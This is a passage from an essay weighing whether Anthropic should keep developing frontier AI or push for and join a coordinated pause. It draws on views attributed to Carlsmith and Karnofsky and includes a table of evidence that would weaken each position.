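Still, a company that stays at the frontier only because no rule requires developers to stop should work hard to get such a rule, and should stop when it arrives. Carlsmith suspects that he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic has. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that companies can help create political will, and that Anthropic should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Axios describes it as the first frontier developer to do so explicitly.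 Amodei also signed the July statement. Whether Anthropic would support a law that stopped its own most profitable work remains untested.

Some people reject the whole comparison. They argue that a company needs the consent of the billions of people it exposes to a risk of death, and that the existence of a worse competitor doesn't remove that need. This objection applies equally to the safest developer and the most careless one, so measuring the gaps between their safety practices doesn't address it.

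### What would change people's minds

Other disagreements depend on facts that could turn out either way.

| Position | Evidence that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic should stay because rivals would race regardless | OpenAI and Google DeepMind slow down when Anthropic does, or accept a verifiable pause that Anthropic refuses |
| Anthropic should stay because it does good that outsiders can't | Its former staff achieve as much at other companies or nonprofits, or Anthropic abandons the useful work once it becomes expensive |
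| Anthropic should leave because it hurries everyone else | Rivals keep the same release schedule during a long absence |
| The gap between companies is too small to matter | Independent tests find large differences in dangerous behavior that persist as models become more capable |

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of how rivals respond. Karnofsky's view gains support if they bring releases forward to take advantage and loses some if they also wait. But companies plan releases months ahead, so six weeks may be too short to show much.

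Much also depends on what Anthropic would do if the case for staying no longer held. A reader asked Carlsmith what conditions would make it right for the company to drop out of the race, and his essay names none. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best way to sound the alarm, but says it would depend on the evidence and the political situation at the time. Even a company that avoids rigid promises, as he recommends, could publish examples of evidence that would make it leave. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out if that became the right choice, given the commercial pressure to carry on.
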